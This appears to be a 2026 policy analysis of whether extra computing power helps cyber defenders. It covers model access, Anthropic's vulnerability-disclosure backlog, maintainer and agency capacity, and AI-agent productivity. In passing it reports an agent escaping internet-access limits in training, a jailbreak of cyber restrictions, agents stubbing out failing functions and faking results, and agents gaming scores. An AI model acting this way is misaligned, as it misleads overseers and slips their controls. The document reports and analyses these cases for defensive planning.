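Approval also lasts only as long as the provider can offer the model. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch. Forlini reports that officials had heard of a jailbreak that got around Fable's restrictions on cyber tasks. The government also initially asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about the model's guardrails.

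SC Media describes the restriction on Anthropic's models as temporary, and Hugging Face was able to try Fable in July. But a company that had built its response plan around either model in early June could have lost access to that model within weeks, through no fault of its own.

Providers can also stop a model themselves. In September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a pause for its most capable models that covered "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" as well as training and evaluation, according to the Press Trust of India. News reports described it mainly as a pause in training, so it may not have affected paying customers. A similar pause that did affect them would seriously hamper defenders, because an investigating agent needs tools to open files, search logs and run decoding programs.

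Such an interruption is especially likely in a crisis caused by AI systems. If a runaway model is attacking other companies, its developer or the government may want to shut it down everywhere, including for any defenders who rely on it. In July, US Congress members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to suspend their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example.

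Handing defenders more chips would not restore a closed model, while an open-weight model already on their own disks would keep working.

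## What happens when AI finds more flaws than people can check and fix?

Hugging Face lost time because the first models it tried refused the work. Anthropic did not have this problem when it began searching open-source software for flaws in February 2026, using an early version of its own Mythos Preview. By late May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects and listed 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic already had the model, the harness, the computing power and the source code, so its results are a good guide to what slows defenders down once they have all four.

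### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge the digital certificates that prove a website is genuine, so a fake bank site would look real to visitors. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-5194 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalog of known flaws. A flaw that Anthropic finds has to go through seven steps before users are safe.

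| Step | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Anthropic's model | Reading the code and producing a crash or a theory of what could go wrong |
| Reproduced | One of six outside security firms, sometimes Anthropic | Triggering the flaw again to confirm that it is real |
| Rated | The model, then the firm, then often the maintainers | Judging the severity, from low to critical |
| Reported | The firm or Anthropic | Looking for an existing fix, then writing to the maintainers in private |
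| Patched | The maintainers | Writing a fix and testing that it breaks nothing else |
| Released | The maintainers | Putting the fix into versions that people can download |
| Installed | Everyone who uses the software | Finding every copy, testing the update and deploying it |

Finding flaws is the only step that consists mainly of running a model. Anthropic normally publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

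A patch doesn't protect users until it is in a release. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews a researcher who looks for security fixes that exist in a project's newest code but are missing from the version people use. Maintainers decide when to release. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of curl, explains that the team brought a release forward by a few weeks to October 14 because of one significant flaw, and included fixes for 21 lesser ones. Curl is a file-transfer tool and was one of the programs in the AI Cyber Challenge.

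Installing a fix can be the slowest step. Business Standard's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (2026) describes a report by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which sell support for open-source software. It cites a study in which companies took 54.81 days on average to fix serious flaws in their applications, and another in which half of the flaws in third-party components remained after 358 days. IBM and Red Hat also estimated that a hypothetical flaw in a common Java tool might require fixes to 285,000 applications, which would take 5.7 million engineering hours, or 20 hours for each application.

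### The count in May 2026

Anthropic published its first detailed figures on May 22. The table follows the flaws that Mythos Preview itself rated high or critical.

| Stage | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model (out of 23,019 of all severities) | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
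| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include about 175 that Anthropic sent without checking, because some maintainers had asked for everything at once. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), an Oracle engineer's post to a security mailing list, copies Anthropic's count of flaws of all severities. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and the maintainers had patched 97, or 6 percent. They had patched 14 percent of the serious flaws but only 22 of the about 1,066 lesser ones, or 2 percent, so they seem to have worked on the dangerous ones first.

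Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, the 90-day period had barely begun for many reports. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches with Claude and probably misses some. Third, its reports were adding to the load of people who already had too much to do. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to design patches. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

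Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account because it sells Claude Security, a tool that scans customers' code and proposes fixes, and a flood of new flaws gives them a reason to buy it. Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), called the publicity around Mythos Preview an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". But a company promoting its model would have little reason to invent a shortage of patches, because the shortage makes the whole effort look less useful.

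### Has the gap closed since?

The latest reading of Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) is from November 2. All the figures below cover every severity.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

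The share has doubled, but the number of reports waiting for a patch has tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic's models flagged about 640 possible flaws a week, Anthropic and its partner firms sent about 150 reports a week, and maintainers patched about 23. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports alone. The real backlog is smaller, since many reports will turn out not to need a patch.

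The 90-day period explains only part of the delay. By late August, all 1,596 reports in the May count were more than 90 days old. The dashboard then showed 421 patches, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Even if all 421 were for those reports, maintainers would have patched only 26 percent of them. Unannounced patches would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot.

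Anthropic says human checking limits the pace. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000. But the November figures suggest that the later steps are even slower. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and only 1,862 of them had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were already known or not worth fixing. For the rest, Anthropic cites limits on capacity, and *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that it considers maintainers' existing workload before contacting them. If the firms could check twice as many flaws, many of the extra ones would probably also wait to be reported.

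An independent count found far fewer fixes. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The dashboard gained 208 over roughly the same period. Anthropic withholds most details of a finding until its disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the difference, although Garrity suspects careless record-keeping. His own search of public records found 442 CVE numbers credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger therefore probably understates the fixes, and the dashboard's 629 is the better estimate.

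Garrity also found that entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger had risen from two to more than 1,600. The label means that two of Anthropic's own findings were the same bug, but Garrity took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. That does happen, and he had earlier found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic wrote to them. Anthropic admits that it had already sent many of the duplicates in its ledger to maintainers, who then had to read about the same bug twice. The harness should have merged them first, as a stage that Cloudflare built does.

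### What the reports look like to a maintainer

Maintainers had trouble with AI-written bug reports before Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described volunteers in March whose inboxes were filling with reports that lacked specific details. The curl project had already closed its bug bounty program because of such reports, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic's reports are better, but somebody still has to read them, and more and more of them reach maintainers without an outside review. By November, 3,225 of its 5,087 reports had done so.

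In October, Anthropic made this a regular service called OSS Scanner. Projects that sign up get free scans, and the results go to them without human review. Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* (2026) that many projects already get more reports than they can handle, and says the service is for those that can keep up.

The curl project signed up, and on November 5 it received 45 reports of vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says he spread them over several days to soften the blow for his team, after "lots of manual fiddling" to enter each one into the project's system. The team reached these verdicts:

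| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a patch that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

The table helps explain the dispute over Anthropic's accuracy. Anthropic says the outside firms confirm 94.2 percent of the findings they review. In curl's batch, 41 of 45 reports (91 percent) described a genuine problem, but only 11 percent described a vulnerability by curl's standards. A firm that reproduces a crash can reasonably call the finding valid, while a maintainer who knows how people use the program may consider the same crash harmless. Curl also raised its bar for vulnerabilities this year, and Anthropic itself had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity.

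All 41 bugs still needed work. Some of the patches that came with the reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. He is thinking of leaving the program if the findings stay this trivial. Curl is an active project that has confirmed 81 vulnerabilities this year, so a smaller project might not have finished reading the reports.

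The model's severity ratings also do little to help maintainers choose which flaws to fix first. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent, according to Garrity's September analysis. He thinks better instructions from a specialist might make the model's ratings more accurate.

### Why some teams fixed hundreds of flaws quickly

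In a single release of its browser, Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws it had found with Mythos Preview. The 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard together made 629 patches in about nine months. Companies using Claude Security were faster still, patching more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic launched it. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the weekly rate for open-source projects since May. These companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview.

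The comparison is rough. Anthropic did not break down the 2,100 by severity or say how many flaws its customers found but did not fix. Some of the patches may also be wrong despite passing every test, as many were in the AI Cyber Challenge. But differences in counting alone are unlikely to explain a factor of 30.

Anthropic attributes most of the difference to who owns the code. A company fixing its own code can assign an engineer, approve the patch and install it without asking anyone outside. Claude Security prepares a patch, and a person at the company accepts or rejects it. An open-source flaw usually has to be disclosed privately to a volunteer, who may be at work or asleep.

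Mozilla's case shows that public source code is not the obstacle to getting flaws fixed. Mozilla employs people to work on Firefox, controls its releases and can send updates directly to users' computers. The wolfSSL maintainers can fix their library just as thoroughly, but every manufacturer that built it into a device then has to update that device.

Outsiders who offer to write the patches face the same problem. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, told Higgins, in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, that after creating and testing a fix, the tricky last step was working with the existing project. He said that open source has always depended on relationships of trust. Maintainers have good reason to be wary, since in 2024 a contributor who had spent years earning the trust of the xz compression project planted a backdoor in it. During an attack by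 a hostile AI, a maintainer would have even more reason to distrust a stranger offering an urgent patch.

One way around this is to fix the software without waiting for its maintainers. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard, had written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects by the end of June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The coalition plans to rebuild the affected projects as hardened versions before the flaws become public, and to combine duplicate reports so that maintainers get them in batches. The hardened versions would protect anyone who installs them, but most users would still depend on the original projects.

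### The staff of the public agencies

Government bodies tell everyone else which flaws matter and whom attackers are targeting, though they do little of the patching themselves. Two American agencies are especially important. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends federal networks and warns the operators of power, water and other essential services. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to entries in the CVE catalog. Many companies' scanning tools rely on these additions.

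CISA lost about 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, after President Trump took office in January 2025. It has been trying to rebuild since:

- In June 2026, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the agency probably needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year.
- In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to study the effect of the cuts. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports their complaint that little is known about how CISA has replaced the lost knowledge.
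- In September, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported on recruits who could not yet start work.
- On November 25, the White House said CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles, expected more than 400 others in the coming months and had waived its hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

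The White House did not say how large the agency would be afterwards. By the time of a Senate hearing on November 19, CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Even if all 600 recruits arrive, they would replace only about three-fifths of the people who left. MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that the administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut $385 million and about 867 positions. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, told the senators that more money does not necessarily mean more security.

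The Cloud Security Alliance reports that new CVE entries at NIST rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and that NIST now adds details only to the highest-risk entries in its database. The alliance is citing its own earlier research, and it gives figures for the workload but not for the staff. A hospital whose software ranks updates by the database's scores will find more and more flaws without a score.

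Hiring more people at either agency would help at the last of the seven steps, because they could tell a water utility which of a hundred updates to install tonight. It would not give curl another maintainer. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at the hearing that CISA had found a threat to water systems in July and sent people to brief those affected. The government can also order its own agencies to act, but not volunteer maintainers or most of the companies that use the software. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* mentions a new requirement for federal agencies to fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days.

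### Which part of the shortage can preparation mend?

The open-source backlog is mostly due to limited capacity to fix flaws. Patches arrived at between 20 and 26 a week both before and after the September reading, while the number of reports kept growing. If a slow start had caused the backlog, patching would have sped up, so the same few people were probably already doing as much as they could.

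Some of the work that uses up maintainers' capacity is avoidable, and that part reflects a lack of readiness. Duplicate reports, inflated severity ratings and 45 findings in one email all take up hours that maintainers could have spent on fixes. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. Tools for merging and ranking findings can be ready before a crisis, and they help the same number of maintainers get more done. The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, has set up a shared response team and a standard disclosure process under the name Akrites, so that finders and maintainers don't have to work out the procedure during an attack.

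The 250 recruits waiting for clearance at CISA are also a readiness problem. They have agreed to come, but under the rules they can't start work until they are cleared. Clearance that takes months comes too late in a crisis that lasts weeks, but a government can clear a reserve of engineers in a quiet year.

Adding maintainers is much slower. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* cites a review of 23 critical open-source projects in which 11 had only one or two maintainers. Chet Ramey alone maintains almost all of Bash, the command program on most Linux machines. The maintainer of libxml2, which many operating systems use to read data files, stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little income. A second Bash maintainer would need time to learn the code and earn Ramey's trust, so hiring would have to happen years before a crisis.

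Most of the money so far has gone to computing. In April, Anthropic promised $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and $4 million for open-source foundations. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven companies to help maintainers check and fix flaws, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for its models to support open-source security, The Next Web (2026) reports. Credits help with patching only to the extent that AI agents can do the maintainers' work.

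Part of that fund is for designs that rule out whole classes of flaws, which would leave less to patch. Stenberg's figures suggest that one popular approach, writing software in a memory-safe language such as Rust, would help only a little. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl has confirmed this year, such a language would most likely have prevented 14.

Defenders may not need to clear the whole backlog. Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws that Garrity tracked. A. Stryker, who works for a security vendor that sells employee training, argues in *AI finds the bugs. Humans still have to fix everything else* that the worst recent breaches mostly involved stolen passwords, deceived employees or compromised suppliers. A hostile AI could try far more flaws than human criminals do, so this pattern may not last. But even if it used a few percent of the flaws, maintainers who fix about 23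 a week could stop much of the damage by choosing the right ones. To choose well, defenders would need severity ratings much closer to the maintainers' own than the ones Claude gave this year.

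## Can AI agents supply the missing staff and tools once a crisis has begun?

In the cases above, much of what defenders lacked was labor for tasks such as writing a harness, testing a model or checking reports. AI agents, which run on accelerators, now do some of this work. If they can do enough of it, a government that hands over chips would also supply the labor to use them. More chips would then shorten ramp-up time, and the number of chips would again be the limit. This objection assumes that compute can easily replace people (an elasticity of substitution well above 1) in a team that has only days to adjust.

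### A year of programming in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of websites, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 at once. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

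He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude recorded the results in a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others searched it for errors, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the new code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full translation took about two days, but none of it ran yet. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, until Bun passed its whole test suite on six platforms.

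Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, but there is outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, so Anthropic had already shipped the rewritten Bun to its customers. Sumner counts 19 things the rewrite broke and says his team has fixed them all.

A defensive harness is much smaller than Bun, so agents could probably write one in a few days. However, Sumner had a lot in place before he began. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could see at once where the new version behaved differently from the old one. Claude Code could already run many agents in loops; Sumner says he would otherwise have had to write his own harness. He had also written the first version of Bun himself, and he had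 the authority to accept the new code.

He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the code undid each other's work. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins, which someone who did not know the program might not have noticed.

More chips would probably not have made the project much faster. Sumner blames some of the delays on the machine the agents worked on, which crashed several times and whose disk could freeze for minutes after one slow search. After Sumner accepted the new version into Bun's main code on May 14, it took another 34 days to appear in a Claude Code release, on June 17.

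### Research with a score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, describes agents that did research as well as programming. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten ways AI models misbehave, including deceiving users, flattering them and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one H200, and get a score based on several public benchmarks. It then posted both the method and the score to a forum, where the other agents could copy and improve the method. The scoring system disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

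The best methods reduced all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising a method. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 percent. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which suggests that they did not need expert guidance for this kind of task.

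This is good evidence for the objection. Earlier in the year, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had written in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that progress in alignment was "bottlenecked by human researchers", and here agents did part of those researchers' job in two days. In a crisis, defenders might want to retrain a model quickly so that attackers cannot trick it. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by having Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of its behavior, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

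The agents needed few chips for training. If all five had each kept an H200 busy for the full 48 hours, the ten failures would have taken 2,400 accelerator-hours, not counting the computing that ran Claude. The 10,000 accelerators in the invented production line would supply a hundred times that many accelerator-hours in a day.

The agents needed good benchmarks more. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 answers for each benchmark before admitting it. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The models also became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The ability check missed these declines because it reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

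### The same model without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on research that no benchmark could grade. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits and time on rented GPUs to write a paper answering each question. The original authors graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

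The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped them after tests too small to be conclusive. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for reasons the human graders later gave too, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, as had most of the AI Cyber Challenge teams. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and failed in similar ways.

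They also tested whether an agent could repair its own tools. After some pilot runs went badly, they gave Claude Fable 5 the full logs and asked it to improve the harness. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none seemed to fix the main problems. Fable 5 had helped improve the loops that rewrote Bun, but in that case Sumner identified the problems and told it what to change.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. Still, their result fits that of Chen and colleagues, who write that their agents have nothing to work toward when a failure has no benchmark.

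Agents can check their own progress on only some defensive tasks. Agents searching for software flaws can do so because a crash shows that an input triggers a flaw. Agents sorting alarms can do so only if someone has recorded which past alarms were real. If a hostile AI does something new, nobody will have a test for it on the first day, and agents may well spend that day improving the wrong thing.

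Even when agents succeed, they often need human help. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

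Suppose, for example, that 1,000 agents each work on a six-hour task, and half of them need ten minutes of a person's time. That adds up to about 83 hours of human work every six hours, enough to keep 14 people busy without a break. With 10,000 agents it would take about 140 people, each of whom would have to understand the task well enough to correct the agent.

### More code, but hardly more careful review

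The best evidence on how AI affects staff comes from a software company that asked its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally checks before they are added. The company set the goal in June 2025 and did not limit spending on AI tools. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

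Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were reviewing more, although these percentages make it look like less. The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the number with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three a month both before and after, so AI multiplied the code while each reviewer did about as much careful checking as before. The rest of the growth was in approvals without any comment and in changes that no person looked at, which became about nine times as common.

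The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which could mean that much of the human review was unnecessary. He et al. accept that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they warn that their measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. Security patches are also harder to check than ordinary features, as shown by the AI-written patches that passed every automatic test but were still wrong.

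Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. This suggests that each doubling of spending on compute yielded about 13 percent more output. The true return was probably higher, because the figures omit spending on Cursor, another tool that some developers were still using in July 2025.

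An unprepared team would probably also gain less than this company did. A developer's output rose by only about 12 percent when they first used AI, and took about nine months of use to double. Gains were also smaller on older software, which is mostly what hospitals and utilities run. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12 percent, too small to distinguish from no effect, compared with 44 percent in newer ones.

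### Permission, records and trust

Agents can write a patch for a power company's control system, but they can't approve installing it. Sumner could replace all of Bun's code because he was in charge of it, but a defender working on somebody else's systems needs the owner's permission, however fast the agents are. Agents also can't replace private records that are missing. If a company never kept logs, they can only guess at what the logs would have contained.

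Trust is harder to classify, because agents can help check each other's work. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, subordinate agents reported false results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most cases the agent had re-run the same training to try to get a luckier score, and none of the cheating ended up in a reported result. Both groups had set up their systems beforehand to look for such problems. Anthropic's research blog describes a study in which teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so adding agents may make the checking more important.

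Adding more reviewers of the same kind may also help less than expected. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. When AI reviewers raised a point that no human had raised, it was correct about 82 percent of the time. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage in about 21 percent of cases, compared with about 3 percent for two people. If code review works the same way, a hundred copies of one model will tend to miss the same flaw. If AI systems caused the crisis, people may also have good reason to doubt the agents, especially if they run on the same model as the attacker.

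How much agents help therefore depends on what causes the delay. Suppose two teams each need 10 days to ramp up in a 14-day crisis, and agents cut the time for building tools by three quarters.

| | Building tools | Getting access | Ramp-up without agents | Ramp-up with agents | Working days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team with access but few tools | 8 days | 2 days | 10 days | 4 days | 10 |
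| Team with most tools but no access | 2 days | 8 days | 10 days | 8.5 days | 5.5 |

Without agents, each team would have four days left to work after preparing. With agents, the first team loses less than half of the crisis to preparation, so doubling its chips would help more than removing the remaining delay. The objection is therefore right for this team, at least until it produces findings faster than reviewers can check them. The second team still loses more than half of the crisis, so removing its wait for access would help more than doubling its chips. If the teams can build tools while they wait for access, agents cut the first team's preparation from eight days to two and don't shorten the second's.

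### Why a vaccine takes months

The limits on what compute can speed up are clearest in defense against an engineered disease. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days after the design |
|---|---|---|
| Design settled | January 13 | 0 |
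| First volunteer injected | March 16 | 63 |
| Trial with 30,000 volunteers begins | July 27 | 196 |
| First results on whether it works | November 16 | 308 |
| US regulators authorize it | December 18 | 340 |

If agents had produced the design instantly, authorization might have come on December 16. The two-day design also relied on years of earlier research into related viruses.

AI can save a lot of time on the paperwork in some of the later steps. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that an AI tool cut the time for drafting applications to start human trials of new drugs by about 97 percent, with experts still refining the drafts. But Moderna finished making its first batch on February 7 and was testing it until February 24. A company can write much of an application while the batch is being made, so faster drafting would have saved a few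 days at most.

The large trial had a minimum length that no computer could reduce. Volunteers received two injections 28 days apart, and the trial counted infections only from two weeks after the second, so each volunteer needed at least six weeks to contribute to the main result. The researchers then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus in daily life, and the first analysis used 95 infections. Regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second injection for half of the volunteers.

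Manufacturing came next. Moderna expected to have about 20 million doses for the United States by the end of 2020, enough for 10 million people, about 3 percent of the population. More accelerators might have helped plan production, but they would not have filled any vials. Software defense also has physical steps, though usually shorter ones, such as sending a technician to replace a controller at a remote pumping station.

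### How much depends on the date

The case that agents can substitute for staff is much stronger than it was in 2025. The AI Cyber Challenge teams built their systems mostly before agents could do work like the Bun rewrite. Even people who follow the field closely have underestimated agents' engineering ability. Before the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, 9 of 11 collaborators who answered a survey expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents resolved every error except a bug in the harness, which the researchers had to patch.

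Better models may also remove some of the weaknesses in judgment. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers. They left Fable 5 out of the first round because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Such limits could stop defenders from using the best model to build countermeasures.

In the study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose as they gained practice, but the models were improving in the same months, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. If better models caused most of the gain, a team that first picks up agents during a crisis in 2027 could be highly productive almost at once. If practice caused most of it, that team would still be near the 12 percent end of the range when the crisis ended.

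Defenders also get capable agents at different times. Sumner works for the company that made his model, so he could use it before the public could. A water utility that received chips that spring would have had to run a weaker, open-weight model. Agents would probably become able to build tools for a utility some months after they could for a leading AI company.

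## What preparation would make extra computing power useful within days?

Agents may be able to write a harness during a crisis, but they can't sign an access agreement or recover logs that a company never kept. Defenders have to arrange access and logging beforehand, along with models that won't refuse the work and people who will respond when called. Most of this is cheap compared with the chips, but it is easy to neglect in a quiet year and tends to break without anyone noticing.

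### Six things to prepare

The table sets out a program for a national response team that expects to receive 10,000 accelerators, as in the invented production line, and to help 20 organizations such as utilities and hospitals. The costs are rough estimates, not published figures, and assume that a skilled employee costs $1,000 a day and that an H200 rents for $4.75 an hour, an eighth of Spheron's price for a server of eight.

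| Item | Purpose | Owner | Rough cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved models, already installed | Avoids refusals, downloads and purchasing on the first night | The team's head of security | $80,000 a year to approve a new model each quarter; $333,000 a year for a server of eight H200s that is always on | With the internet disconnected, the model analyzes real attack commands |
| A harness that runs at 10 and 100 times its normal scale | Turns a sudden delivery of chips into checked results | The engineers who would run it in a crisis | $19,000 for four hours on 1,000 accelerators; $190,000 on 10,000 | It finds known flaws in old programs without crashing or filing duplicates |
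| Access to logs, code and build systems | Lets outsiders start work on someone else's systems | Each organization that owns them | $100,000 per organization in the first year | An outside engineer logs in and builds the software from scratch |
| A roster of trained engineers and reviewers | Stops findings from piling up unchecked | A national cyber agency | $1.6 million a year for 160 people, ten days each | The agency phones everyone on the same night |
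| Written authority to act | Lets someone shut a system down or install a fix at once | The head of each organization | $20,000 per organization | A duty manager isolates a test system on a Sunday without asking anyone senior |
| A ranked list of jobs | Avoids a day of meetings about where to begin | The agency that receives the compute | $400,000 a year for two staff | The duty officer starts the top three jobs within an hour |

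The program would cost about $5.3 million in its first year with four of the smaller harness trials and two of the larger ones. Renting 10,000 H200s for a 14-day crisis would cost about $16 million. The $5.3 million doesn't include building the harness. DARPA paid each AI Cyber Challenge finalist $2 million for the last year of that work, and tools made for one kind of organization can cost far more, judging by the $40 million hospital program that Ee and Kraprayoon describe.

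The harness needs an expensive test because some failures appear only at full scale, as in the contest rehearsals. A team that normally uses 100 accelerators could pass every test at that scale and still fail at 10,000. It should run the trial on 1,000 first, where it will probably find many of the same faults for a tenth of the price.

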